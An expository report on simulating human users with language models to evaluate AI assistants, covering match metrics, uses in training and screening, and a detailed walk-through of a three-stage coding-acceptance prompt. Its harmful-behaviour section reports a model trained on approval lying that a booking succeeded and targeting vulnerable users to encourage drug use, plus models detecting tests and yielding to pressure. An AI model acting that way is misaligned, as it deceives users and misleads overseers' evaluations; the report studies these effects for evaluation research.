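# Simulating human users to evaluate AI assistants through staged prompting

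## What a simulated user is

A simulated user is a language model that researchers prompt or train to act as the person an AI assistant is serving. Researchers use one when they want to know how people would respond to an assistant but cannot test it with enough people. The user model is the particular language model that plays the user, and the assistant is the AI system under evaluation that makes suggestions.

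Programming offers a simple case. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a code editor built for a study with 243 participants. When a programmer stops typing for two seconds, the assistant proposes the next few lines in grey at the cursor. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing tab, and rejects it by pressing escape or continuing to type. The log records the code before and after the cursor, the suggestion, and whether it was accepted, so a programmer who reads the suggestion and dislikes it leaves the same entry as one who ignores it. The acceptance rate, which is the share of suggestions the user accepts, measures choices rather than productivity. The study found that acceptance went along with how helpful programmers thought the assistant was, but not necessarily with how well they performed.

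The usual way to test a coding model is to run its code against a fixed set of tests and record a pass or a fail. That works for finished code, but not for a programmer's decision to accept or reject a suggestion, because the decision changes what happens next. If the programmer accepts, the new lines become part of the file, the next suggestion builds on them, and a mistake in them may turn up ten minutes later as a bug. If the programmer rejects them and writes something else, the next suggestion starts from different code. A recording of someone using one assistant therefore stops being useful as soon as another assistant proposes something different, since nobody knows how that person would have reacted.

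Davidson, Romeo and colleagues (2023), in *User Simulation with Large Language Models for Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue*, point out that the user's lines in a recorded conversation cannot adapt, so a system can lose marks for a reasonable reply that differs from the recorded one. Pan, Shar and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Talk*, shortened the problem statements in three coding benchmarks to one-sentence summaries and had a simulated user supply the missing details as feedback. The ten coding models they tested often ranked differently than on the fixed test, some by four places. This is evidence that interaction affects the ranking, but it doesn't show that the new ranking is correct, because no real programmers took part.

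### Language models, prompts and sampling

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Picking the token at random according to these probabilities is called sampling. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities. Lower temperatures favor the most likely tokens more strongly, and higher temperatures make the probabilities more even. If the model gives token i a raw score z_i, its probability at temperature T is proportional to exp(z_i / T).

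If a user model at temperature 1 answers "accept" 60% of the time and "reject" 40%, then at temperature 0.5 the split becomes 69% to 31%. At temperature 0, where by convention the model always takes the top option, it accepts every time. A researcher who uses temperature 0 gets a repeatable answer but never sees the rejections, which matters if the aim is to imitate a group of people who disagree with each other. Davidson and colleagues tried a range of temperatures and chose 0.5 as a reasonable balance between varied language and a simulated user that stuck to its goal.

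The model's input usually has two parts. The system prompt holds standing instructions for the whole exchange, and the user prompt holds the message the model must answer next. The term "user prompt" is confusing when a language model plays the user, because that prompt typically comes from the researcher's script and contains the assistant's suggestion. Either part can include a persona, which is a description of the person the model should play, such as a data analyst with two years of Python experience and a deadline.

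Researchers can also tell the model to write out its reasoning step by step before it answers. Each new token depends on the text before it, so this reasoning can shift the probabilities of the final answer, though not necessarily towards what a person would do.

In staged prompting, the researcher gives the user model its situation, reasoning task and decision in separate prompts or steps. The context stage describes who the simulated user is, what they want and what they can see. In the reasoning stage, the model writes its thoughts on the assistant's suggestion before it can make a choice. In the decision stage, it chooses one option from a fixed list, such as accept or reject.

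### Judges and survey respondents

A simulated user differs from an LLM judge, which is a language model that grades an output or a conversation without playing the user. People have used LLM judges since 2023, and Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, describe this as the dominant way of evaluating language models. A judge gets a question like "which of these two answers is better?" A simulated user gets one more like "you are this person, this has just appeared on your screen, do you take it?" The answers can differ. A judge may rightly approve twenty lines of correct code that the programmer rejects because she had another design in mind, or fail a suggestion that she accepts because the bug is hard to see.

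The right temperature also differs between a judge and a simulated user. A judge should give the same verdict twice, and Norman and colleagues cite tests in which repeated verdicts agreed more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% at temperature 1. In a simulated population, the researcher may want some of that variation.

The information given to the simulator also matters. *SimulatorArena* (2025) treats the simulator, the assistant and the rater as separate parts and gives the simulator and the assistant different information, because otherwise the assistant could finish the task without engaging the user. Pan and colleagues gave their simulated user the full problem and a correct solution so that its feedback would be good. That makes sense for studying how coding models use feedback, but it would be a strange way to study acceptance, since a programmer who already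 has the correct solution hardly needs the assistant.

The other close relative is the survey respondent played by a model. In silicon sampling, a language model receives a persona made of demographic attributes (female, in her thirties), fills in a questionnaire as that person, and repeats this for many personas (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026, *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*). No assistant is involved, and the questions are usually fixed in advance.

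That makes survey simulation easier to check, and the work of checking it is further along. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counts a simulator as worth r respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of r people. Sixteen simulators were worth between 6 and 23 respondents on older surveys, and between 7 and 49 on polls taken after the models' training. Most of these models estimated the percentages directly instead of playing a person, and a panel of sixteen personas did not consistently do better.

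### Two jobs

A simulated user can produce the user's side of the interaction and rate the assistant afterwards, as a customer fills in a satisfaction form. Rating resembles judging, but the rating is supposed to come from the person who was served. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested both roles separately. They replaced the simulated customers in a benchmark of airline and shop requests with 451 real people, then compared 31 user models with them.

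A user model that was good at one job was not necessarily good at the other. Of the sixteen user models in the main table, Claude 3 Haiku came closest to people in its ratings, with 78 points out of 100, but was furthest from them in communication style, with 22. Groups of people compared with each other scored 97 on ratings and 87 on style. So a good result on ratings is only weak evidence that a user model's actions can be trusted, and vice versa. From here on, this report mainly covers one action, the choice to accept or reject a suggestion.

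### From dialogue systems to language models

Simulated users are older than today's language models. Around 2000, researchers wanted spoken dialogue systems, such as those for booking flights by phone, to learn by trial and error when to ask and when to confirm. That took far more conversations than the thousand or so in a typical collection, according to *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (2006). Some early simulators followed deterministic rules. The first statistical one, from 1997, predicted the user's next action from the system's last action alone, so a simulated caller could ask to fly from New York in one turn and to New York in the next. Later designs gave the user an explicit goal. *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (2007) added an agenda, a stack of things the user still has to say. (A POMDP system keeps probabilities over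 what the user may have meant.) If the simulated user wants a bar that serves beer and the system offers a wine bar, a correction goes on top of the stack. A system trained with this simulator, whose parameters were set by hand, completed 145 of 160 dialogues with 40 real people. But *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) reports that systems fitted too closely to one simulator often did poorly with another, or with humans.

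Neural networks trained on recorded behaviour came next. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that they need a lot of data and that their behaviour is hard to interpret. From about 2023, researchers began using prompted language models instead. Davidson and colleagues gave theirs two example conversations and a goal, with no further training. Earlier work had aimed for the highest possible rate of completed tasks, but they wanted a simulated user that succeeded about as often as people do. Balog and Zhai (2025), in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, describe the wider change as a move from predicting a choice among listed actions to generating anything a user might write. Accepting or rejecting code is a problem of the older kind, a choice between two options that a classifier trained on logs could predict. A language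 model can attempt it without such logs, but it often knows too much and responds too perfectly, which Balog and Zhai (2025), in *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI*, call the "superuser" effect. They also argue that a simulator can be useful without being perfect, though this leaves open what it must get right.

### Four kinds of match

Take two invented assistants, with real programmers and simulated ones responding to each.

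| | Real acceptance rate | Simulated acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 8% | 60% |
| Assistant B | 6% | 45% |

A level match means that simulated and real users accept about equally often. The rates here don't match in level, because the simulated ones are seven and a half times the real ones. A ranking match means that simulated and real users put the assistants in the same order. The rankings here do match, with A ahead of B in both columns, so a team that only wants to pick the more accepted assistant would pick correctly.

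I would not rely heavily on that with only two assistants, though, because a random guess gets the order right half the time. We also need enough data to be confident of the real order. A gap between 8% and 6% needs roughly 1,250 suggestions per assistant to reach about twice its standard error, and more if many of them went to the same few programmers.

An effect match means that a change in the assistant's behaviour shifts simulated and real choices by about the same amount. Suppose B differs from A only in making longer suggestions. The change lowers acceptance by 2 percentage points among real programmers and 15 among simulated ones, so the effect does not match in percentage points. It does match in relative terms, because both rates fall by a quarter. Reports of an effect match therefore have to state the scale, and percentage points are the safer default because they translate directly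 into a number of suggestions.

An individual match means that the simulated user makes the same choice that a particular person made in the same situation. Acceptance rates alone reveal little about this. If the simulated and real rates on the same suggestions are 60% and 8%, the choices must differ on at least 52% of them, but equal rates don't guarantee that the same suggestions were accepted. Suppose real programmers accept 80 suggestions out of 1,000 and simulated ones accept a completely different 80. The rates are identical and the choices agree in 840 cases, but all 840 are rejections. A simulated user that rejected every suggestion would agree with the real programmers more often, in 920 cases.

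Raw agreement therefore needs a correction for chance. Cohen's kappa is (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected from the two sets of rates alone. For the simulated user that rejects everything, p_o and p_e are both 0.92, so kappa is zero. The correction is also large in practice. On one standard test of LLM judges, Norman and colleagues found that 85% raw agreement with human verdicts corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48.

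Kumagae and Kaneko found a related failure in surveys. They built artificial respondents by drawing each answer independently from the human totals. This method reproduces the totals for every question but produces combinations of answers unlike those of real people. In their main tests on two US surveys, respondents simulated by six language models covered the real respondents even less well than these artificial ones did. Correcting the models' answers to fit the human totals narrowed the gap, but a simple statistical model that also captured how pairs of answers go together still did better.

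## What simulated users are used for

A simulated user only has to resemble people in the ways that affect the researcher's decision. Researchers mostly use simulated users for four purposes, which require different kinds of resemblance.

| Purpose | What the researcher wants to know | Match needed |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing assistants | Which assistant is better | Ranking match |
| Screening designs before a human study | Whether a change is worth testing on people, and with how many | Effect match |
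| Supplying feedback for training | Which replies to reinforce | Effect match that still holds after training |
| Testing for harmful behaviour | Whether users can lead an assistant into harm, and how often | Plausible behaviour for "whether", level match for "how often" |

### Comparing assistants

Pan and colleagues report that human studies of coding assistants usually cover three models at most. They tested ten with a simulated user. In each of up to five rounds, the simulated user gave feedback on the model's latest attempt in one of four forms: a sentence, a paragraph, a rewritten question, or corrections to particular lines of code. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, the ten models' code passed 66% of test cases on average with paragraph feedback and 18% with rewritten questions. When the models received the full problem and no feedback, their code passed 70%.

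The ranking of the models also depended on the form of feedback, with the stronger models mostly staying near the top and the weaker ones moving around. Pan and colleagues used one form per run to isolate its effect, whereas real programmers mix them. They warn against using their pipeline as an approximation of actual users, so its rankings still need checking against real programmers. Results from tau-bench, a benchmark in which a user model plays an airline or shop customer, also need checking against real customers.

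RealHumanEval could supply some of that evidence for how programmers accept and reject code. On average, programmers accepted 11.3% of the 5,204 suggestions in its log. In 2024, Mozannar and colleagues proposed building simulators from these logged choices so that researchers could evaluate more models than a human study can cover. They said a simulator should first reproduce the trends they found among real programmers.

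Programmers accepted 15% of suggestions from GPT-3.5, 9% from CodeLlama-7b and 5% from CodeLlama-34b. A simulated user that judged suggestions mainly on code quality would probably rank CodeLlama-34b above CodeLlama-7b. Real programmers seem to have done the opposite, perhaps because CodeLlama-34b's suggestions were often irrelevant to the existing code or in the wrong programming language. But the difference between 9% and 5% was not statistically significant, so the only firm ranking for a simulator to reproduce is GPT-3.5 above CodeLlama-34b, which is an easy test.

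Even if simulated users ranked assistants by acceptance rate exactly as real users do, the ranking could favor the wrong assistant. Across autocomplete and chat, programmers with CodeLlama-34b finished tasks 64 seconds faster on average than those without an assistant, while those with CodeLlama-7b took 10 seconds longer. There were too few participants to be certain of either difference, but these task times rank the two models in the opposite order from their acceptance rates.

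### Screening designs before a human study

A design team usually has more ideas than it can test with real people. For example, the programmers in RealHumanEval asked for suggestions that were less frequent, shorter and didn't stop halfway through a function. A team could test each of these changes on simulated programmers first, then try the most promising one with real people.

To plan a human study, the team needs to know the size of the effect as well as its direction. For the two invented assistants described earlier, about 90 suggestions per assistant would seem enough to confirm the gap based on the simulated acceptance rates, but the real rates require roughly 1,250. A team that relied on the simulation would make its study far too small and would probably conclude that the change made no difference.

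The RealHumanEval log can be used to check whether a user model responds to suggestion length as programmers do, because the software randomly set the maximum length of each suggestion between 10 and 120 tokens. If programmers accepted short suggestions more often, it wasn't because those suggestions appeared on easier tasks. A researcher could show a user model the same suggestions and see whether its acceptance rate changes with length by the same amount.

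GIDEA, a platform built for screening, simulates participants with personas and daily routines who react to an assistant that makes suggestions unprompted. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GIDEA reproduces findings from published user studies. This is encouraging, but those findings may have been in the user model's training data, and a simulation can get the direction of a finding right and its size wrong. Studies published after the model was trained would be a better test.

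An assistant's score also depends heavily on which model plays the user. Xuan and colleagues paired one trained assistant with three user models and measured how often its decision to speak up or stay silent suited the user. The score was 0.88 with GPT-4.1, which had also helped generate the training data, 0.55 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.40 with Llama 3.1 70B. Yet Llama gave the assistant the highest ratings for overall quality. Because the comparison included only one assistant, we can't tell whether the gap between two designs would have changed as much. A team can check this for its own designs by running both with several user models.

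### Supplying feedback for training

In training, the simulated user's ratings change the assistant. If the simulator rates a kind of reply higher than people would, training will tend to make such replies more common, because it favors whatever scores well. A simulator may therefore predict people's reactions to the assistant's current replies but not to those it gives after training.

In *ProPerSim*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained a home assistant on ratings from simulated users. They wrote 32 personas and had a language model act out each one's days in a simulated house. Every two and a half minutes, the assistant decided whether to recommend something, such as a book to go with an espresso. It produced two candidates each time, and the simulated user scored both out of 4, with one point each for content, timing, frequency and manner. Training at the end of each simulated day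 made the assistant more likely to produce the kind of candidate that had scored higher.

Over 14 simulated days, the average score rose from 2.2 to about 3.3, and the assistant went from making 24 recommendations an hour to about 6. One persona required about ten days on a single A100 GPU and $30 in API fees, or about 320 GPU-days and $960 for all 32 personas.

Three graduate students judged 91% of the simulated ratings reasonable, but they had read the user model's reasons along with its scores, which makes it easier to agree. Nobody used the assistant in daily life. Kim and colleagues call six recommendations an hour a more user-friendly level. It is, compared with 24, but it is still one every ten minutes, and I doubt many people would put up with that all day.

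Xuan and colleagues trained on a larger simulated population and then brought in real people. They gave each of 1,000 personas a week of activities and recorded how the personas reacted to an assistant's proposals, which produced about 100,000 training examples for a model small enough to run on a phone. Most of the benefit came from the first 100 personas. Going from 100 to 1,000 brought no overall improvement, possibly because the extra personas mostly repeated preferences already in the data.

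In the human study, 34 people each saw ten everyday situations with two replies, one from the personalised assistant and one from a baseline. They picked the personalised reply 62% of the time. The personas behind those replies were synthetic and the participants knew nothing about them, so the figure doesn't measure how well the assistant learned a real person's tastes.

The 62% result is also less certain than 340 choices might suggest. If all 340 were independent, it would be more than four standard errors above chance. If each person's ten choices were so alike that they counted as one, it would be about 1.4 standard errors above chance. The actual figure is somewhere in between. Xuan and colleagues call the result "descriptive evidence" that people noticed the personalisation, and say their results don't support using simulation in place of real-user evaluation. A stricter check would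 be to train assistants against different simulators and test each assistant on real people.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) came closer to testing whether an effect match survives training. Its simulated buyers, 20 personas played by GPT-4o-mini, read two sales pitches for a product, wrote down their thoughts and chose one. El and Zou trained a small Llama model on those choices and thoughts. Simulated buyers then preferred the trained model's pitches to the untrained model's 55.9% of the time. Real people preferred them in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, with a margin of error of roughly three points.

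The simulated and human effects match well, though this is a single comparison. The same training barely helped a second model, Qwen, whose pitches won only 50.5% of the time with simulated buyers. Showing Qwen's pitches to people as well would have been a useful test of whether the simulator is also right when there is almost no effect.

The trained Llama model also misrepresented products slightly more often, in 2.6% of pitches, up from 2.3%. Across sales, elections and social media, harmful content increased in nine out of ten comparisons. So a simulated buyer can predict real buyers well and still be a bad source of training feedback, because real buyers can be persuaded by exaggeration too.

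### Testing for harmful behaviour

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Honest reports of the error tended to get a thumbs-down. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip.

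In another setting, users talked to a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use, and some approved of replies that encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2% of users responded this way, the assistant learned to identify them from their background and encouraged them, while treating the others properly. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the model's scores on safety tests but hardly reduced the harm. Using an LLM judge to filter out bad conversations helped more, though it sometimes left subtler manipulation behind.

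Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users so that harmful replies could win their approval, and they concede that the feedback doesn't represent real users in every setting. Their argument requires only that a small minority of real people reward such replies. I think the simulation is enough to show that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation. It doesn't show how common this would be in a real product, which depends on how many such people there are and how easily the assistant can identify them.

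Some later evidence comes from real users, and it is milder. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production team that built models to predict when users would click thumbs-up. The team found these models unsuitable as a direct training target. Users tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes, so the models gave higher scores to flattery. Users rarely click it in response to a clarifying question, so the models also gave higher scores to long answers. The team now uses the predictions only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies.

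Other researchers use simulated users to test whether finished assistants give way under pressure. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had a user model play someone who insists on a false claim for up to 25 turns. The user model answered each reply with a new one-sentence argument and never conceded. An LLM judge recorded a collapse when the assistant asserted the false claim as its own view.

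On questions with false factual premises, GPT-5.6 Terra had failed on 25% after five turns and 65% after 25, while Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 51% to 97%. These figures include a few questions that the assistant got wrong at the start. The four commercial models ranked in the same order after five turns as after 25, both here and in a second test with stereotypes, but their failure rates depended heavily on how long the user kept going. Few real people would argue for 25 turns about how traffic lights detect cars, so the 97% does not estimate how often Gemini gives way in ordinary use.

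Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, object that SPINE amounts to near-continuous cross-examination. Their simulated users send five messages, which may include a new fact or a personal worry as well as pressure, and the judge scores flattery separately from warranted sympathy. The eight assistants they tested tended to give in, or to turn cold when told to put accuracy first. The failure rates in FIGS aren't estimates of everyday behaviour either, because Pulipaka and colleagues built each scenario twice and kept the version on which a particular model failed, if there was one. This makes the test harder, which helps distinguish between assistants.

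Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has released Petri, an open-source tool in which an automated agent runs conversations with simulated users and scores the results. It lets a researcher test a hypothesis with a few minutes of hands-on work. But Anthropic reports that many capable models can recognise a test and adjust their behaviour, so a good result may overstate how safe they are. An unconvincing simulated user could reveal the test.

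### What simulation adds and what it lacks

Simulation allows experiments that would be difficult or unethical with people. A researcher can return a simulated programmer to the same line of code and show a different suggestion, whereas a real programmer would remember the first one. Williams and colleagues' chatbot encouraged drug use, but nobody was harmed because the users were simulated. Simulation also makes tests easier to repeat. Pulipaka and colleagues kept their 500 scenarios fixed and used a user model with openly available weights, so that only the assistant changes between evaluations. The simulated user's wording still varies because it responds to what the assistant writes.

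However, a user model has nothing at stake, even when it plays an investor who is worried about losing their savings. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with people in the US, the UK and India on public policy, finance and health. The researchers attached real-world stakes to the participants' decisions to see whether an AI system changed what people did as well as what they believed.

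Fatigue and interruption are hard to simulate. In RealHumanEval, programmers were three to ten times as likely to accept suggestions they had asked for as ones they hadn't, and some complained that unrequested suggestions broke their train of thought. A user model isn't in the middle of anything when a suggestion arrives. The researcher can write into the prompt that the programmer is tired or busy, but needs data on real people to know how much that should lower acceptance.

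Preferences also change with use. Xuan and colleagues gave their personas written summaries of earlier interactions, so that a bad experience on Monday could affect a reaction on Thursday. They point out that many real people don't yet know what they want from an assistant that offers help unprompted, so even human data collected today may not describe the same people later. Their system also counts an ignored suggestion as a rejection, as the RealHumanEval log does, although the person may have been busy.

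## A three-stage prompt for accepting or rejecting code

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, simulated a programmer who reads each suggestion from a coding assistant and writes down some thoughts about it before accepting or rejecting it. They published the prompts in full, so we can follow one suggestion from beginning to end. They ran the prompts with two different user models and also tried their assistant on 18 real programmers, though the simulated and real choices are harder to compare than they seem.

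Empower is a method meant to train an assistant that writes the predictable parts of a program and leaves the real decisions to the programmer. It cuts existing programs off partway and trains a small language model on the longest continuation to which a language model assigns a high enough probability. The name comes from empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions affect what happens later.

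### One suggestion through three prompts

Here is an invented problem: read a list of n numbers and print how many of them are larger than the number just before. After a few turns, the simulated user has written this:

```python
n = int(input())
a = list(map(int, input().split()))
count = 0
```

The assistant's prompt contains this code but not the problem, so the assistant has to guess what the programmer is trying to do. It suggests three more lines:

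```python
for i in range(n):
    if a[i] > a[i-1]:
        count += 1
```

This looks right but has a small bug. The loop starts at i = 0, where a[i-1] is a[-1], which in Python is the last number in the list. So the program also compares the first number with the last one. For the list 1 2 3 it still prints the correct answer, 2, but for 3 1 2 it prints 2 instead of 1. Starting the loop at 1 would fix it.

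Ellis and colleagues start the simulated user with a system prompt that gives the model the role of an expert Python programmer who has to write a program that passes all the tests. An automated assistant will sometimes propose completions, and the model can't change code that is already in the program. The model can choose "accept" to add the suggestion to the program, "reject" to leave it out, or "finish" to stop writing and run the tests.

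The system prompt also instructs the model to accept any suggestion that introduces no bugs and either helps solve the problem or improves the code. It repeats this rule in slightly different words, then warns against rejecting a suggestion for being "minor" or "short". Incomplete suggestions are acceptable too, because the model can add to them later. Under this rule, the loop above is easy to reject once the model finds its bug.

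The reasoning prompt comes next and contains the program so far, the program with the suggestion added, and a diff, which lists the lines that differ between the two. For our loop, the diff is three new lines, each marked with a plus sign. The context stage is therefore split across two prompts. The system prompt covers who the simulated user is and what they want, and the top half of the reasoning prompt covers what they can see.

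The bottom half is the reasoning stage. The model must assess the suggestion in writing, particularly whether it solves the problem correctly or introduces a bug. The model may not write new code or choose an action at this stage.

Because the model samples its words, it could assess the same code differently in different runs. In one run, it might work through the case i = 0, identify the negative index, and write that the first comparison is wrong. In another, it might write that the loop compares each number with the previous one and counts the increases, as the problem requires.

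The decision prompt then lists the three actions again for the model to choose one, with a reminder to finish only if it is confident that its code is correct. The model will probably answer "reject" after the text about the negative index and "accept" after the other text. The suggestion is the same in both runs, so the choice depends mostly on what the model's reasoning happened to cover.

The prompts have two flaws. First, the system prompt describes the procedure in two incompatible ways. According to one line, the model should end its thoughts with a single word giving its action, but according to another a few lines later, a separate prompt will ask for the action. The reasoning prompt follows the second description. The first line may be left over from an earlier design with only one prompt, and it probably does little harm.

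The other open question, which could matter more, is where the model gets the problem statement. According to the system prompt, the model will receive one, but none of the three templates for accepting and rejecting code has a place for it. It may come from earlier messages in the conversation. If it doesn't, the model has only the code to go on, which isn't enough to tell whether our loop is wrong. If the problem arranged the numbers in a circle, for example, comparing the first number with the last would be correct.

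### Writing the rest of the program

After each accept or reject, the same user model writes the next piece of code under a different set of prompts. These do include the problem statement, any starter code, and an instruction to write a correct program in a single attempt, but they don't mention an assistant. Ellis and colleagues limit each piece to 10 tokens. The assistant then makes its next suggestion, and the cycle repeats for up to 50 rounds per problem.

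If the simulated user rejected our loop, 10 tokens are about enough to write "for i in range(1, n):", and the next suggestion will build on a correct first line. If it accepted, the faulty loop stays, because the simulated user can only add code at the end. A real programmer could change "range(n)" to "range(1, n)" in a couple of seconds, but the simulated user would have to write an extra line to subtract the false count. It will more likely print the count, finish, and fail the first test where the first number is larger than the last.

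The limits of 50 turns and 10 tokens per turn mean that the simulated user can write at most 500 tokens by itself, so any longer program has to contain accepted suggestions. A person who could type only 10 tokens at a time would surely rely on the assistant more, but the prompts don't mention either limit, so the model decides whether to accept code without this information.

One round takes up to four model calls: the suggestion, the reasoning, the decision and the next piece of code. Ellis and colleagues used 554 problems from a recent release of LiveCodeBench, so the models are less likely to have seen them in training. Testing one assistant takes up to about 110,000 calls. About a quarter of these are for the reasoning stage, so it would be useful to know what that stage contributes.

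### Scoring the result

Ellis and colleagues report three scores for each assistant. The solve rate, which they call pass@1, is the share of problems for which the final program passes every test. The second score is the acceptance rate. They add a third because either of these can mislead. The acceptance rate can be high because suggestions look good, even if they then break the program, as our loop does, and the solve rate can be high because the user ignored the assistant and solved the problems alone.

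The third score is the discounted pass rate. A program that fails any test scores 0, and a correct program scores

0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

where the tokens read are the ones in the assistant's suggestions and the tokens written are the user's own. Suppose the simulated user reads 400 tokens and writes 100 on the way to a correct program. The exponent is 40 + 50 = 90, and the score is 0.91. With an assistant that makes longer suggestions, the user might read 2,000 tokens and write the same 100. Now the exponent is 200 + 50 = 250, and the score falls to 0.78. The discounted pass rate is the average over all problems, including the zeros.

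The formula weights writing a token five times as heavily as reading one. Ellis and colleagues chose these weights because writing code is often harder than checking it, and to keep the scores of long correct programs from falling towards zero. They didn't measure either kind of effort in people. If reading counted as much as writing, the two programs above would score 0.78 and 0.35, and the penalty for the longer suggestions would be more than three times as large.

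GitHub originally tuned Copilot, its coding assistant, for the highest possible acceptance rate. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company then realized that this could favor many short, simple suggestions, which wasn't what developers needed.

### Results with two user models

Ellis and colleagues trained three small models as assistants and compared each with several alternatives. "Base" is the same small model without the extra training, and "Base-10" is Base with its suggestions cut off at 10 tokens. They also used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train assistants to continue existing solutions for a fixed 10 or 20 tokens (SFT-10 and SFT-20). Gemma-3-27B simulated the user in one set of runs, and Llama-3.3-70B did in the other.

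| Small model | Version | Accepted, Gemma as user | Solved, Gemma as user | Accepted, Llama-70B as user | Solved, Llama-70B as user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Empower | 67.0% | 17.6% | 31.7% | 28.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base-10 | 64.9% | 6.4% | 53.7% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 38.3% | 6.4% | 29.7% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Empower | 63.0% | 17.8% | 48.8% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Base-10 | 58.2% | 9.0% | 59.2% | 19.8% |
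| Qwen3-8B | Base | 40.0% | 9.2% | 35.1% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | Empower | 65.9% | 17.0% | 45.9% | 24.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | Base-10 | 53.0% | 6.2% | 59.7% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | Base | 31.2% | 8.6% | 29.9% | 16.1% |

Empower has the highest solve rate in every comparison, whichever model plays the user. Most of its leads are large, the exception being Qwen3-8B with Llama-70B as the user, where it is only two points ahead of Base-10 and each figure has a standard error of about two points.

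The acceptance rates are much less stable. For the Llama-3.1-8B assistant, Empower and Base-10 are practically tied when Gemma plays the user, at 67.0% and 64.9%. When Llama-70B plays the user, Empower drops to 31.7% and Base-10 to 53.7%, a gap of about seven standard errors. The ranking reverses most clearly with Qwen3-14B, where Empower leads Base-10 by 13 points with Gemma and trails it by 14 points with Llama-70B. Each of those gaps is about four standard errors. A team choosing by acceptance rate could therefore pick either version, depending on which model played the user.

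The two halves of the table differ in the assistants' training data as well as in the simulated user. In each half, the assistants had trained on solutions written by the model that played the user, either Gemma or Llama-70B. "Empower" is therefore a different assistant in each half, and differences between the halves can't be attributed to the user model alone.

The untrained assistants, Base and Base-10, help separate the effect of the new user model from that of the new training data, because they are the same in both setups. When the user model changes from Gemma to Llama-70B, Base-10's acceptance rate changes by −11, +1 and +7 points for the three small models, and Base's changes by −9, −5 and −1. Empower's falls by 35, 14 and 20 points. Llama-70B is not generally that much stricter, so the new training data probably explains a good part of Empower's drop. The best check would be to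 pair the assistants trained on Gemma's solutions with Llama-70B as the user.

The design is also slightly circular, because each assistant practised on text written by Gemma, the model that later judged its suggestions. No assistant gets to practise on a future customer's own code in this way. Knowing the user's style is evidently not enough to secure high acceptance, since SFT-10 and SFT-20 trained on the same solutions and Gemma accepted only 23% to 46% of their suggestions, compared with 53% to 65% for Base-10.

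Comparing Base with Base-10 shows why acceptance rate should be read alongside another measure. Cutting suggestions off at 10 tokens raised the acceptance rate by 18 to 30 points in all six pairings of a small model with a user model. The solve rate never changed by more than 2.4 points and fell slightly more often than it rose, which is the pattern GitHub describes.

The prompt partly explains this result. A ten-token fragment has little room for a bug, and the simulated user isn't allowed to reject it for being short. Length can't be the whole explanation, because SFT-10 also suggests about 10 tokens at a time but has a far lower acceptance rate than Base-10. Ellis and colleagues don't explain that difference.

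Empower also has the highest discounted pass rate in all six pairings, but this lead comes from solving more problems, and there is no sign that it saves the programmer effort on the problems it solves. Dividing the discounted pass rate by the solve rate gives the average score of the correct programs. With the Llama-3.1-8B assistant and Llama-70B as the user, that average is 0.74 for Empower and 0.81 for Base-10. Empower's average is also slightly lower than Base-10's in the other five pairings, though some of those differences are small enough to be due to rounding. Perhaps the extra problems Empower solves are the longer ones.

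A solve rate also measures the combined performance of the user and the assistant. With the untrained Llama-3.1-8B assistant, replacing Gemma with Llama-70B as the user raises the solve rate from 6.4% to 17.0%, about as much as Empower's training adds. Neither results table includes the simulated user working alone, so we can say that one assistant is better than another, but we can't tell whether any of them is better than having no assistant.

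The abstract on the project page gives an average increase of 192% in the solve rate over "an SFT baseline". The closest match in the tables is a single pairing, the Llama-3.1-8B assistant with Llama-70B as the user, where the solve rate rises from 9.7% with SFT-20 to 28.2% with Empower. Averaged over the three small models, the increase over SFT-20 is still large, at 98% with Llama-70B as the user and 117% with Gemma. The abstract of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* published by the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 omits the simulated results and includes only the study with people.

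### Eighteen real programmers

In that study, each of the 18 participants worked on one of two small Python problems. One was to move a player around a grid with squares of lava, and the other was to simulate a keyboard with special keys that change everything typed after them, for example by doubling the consonants. Participants spent 25 minutes on the problem without help. Then they opened the same problem again and spent 15 minutes with one assistant and 15 minutes with another. Ellis and colleagues randomised the order of the assistants and hid it from both the researcher and the participants.

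Both assistants used Llama-3.1-8B. One was a version of Empower, and the other was Base-20, the untrained model with its suggestions cut off at 20 tokens.

Fourteen of the 18 said they would enjoy Empower more in practice. The reported p-value of 0.015 is the probability of getting 14 or more heads in 18 fair coin tosses. A two-sided test, which also counts equally lopsided results in favor of Base-20, gives 0.03. That is reasonable evidence for such a small group. Seventeen also said they had to delete Empower's work less often. Only 11 found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance.

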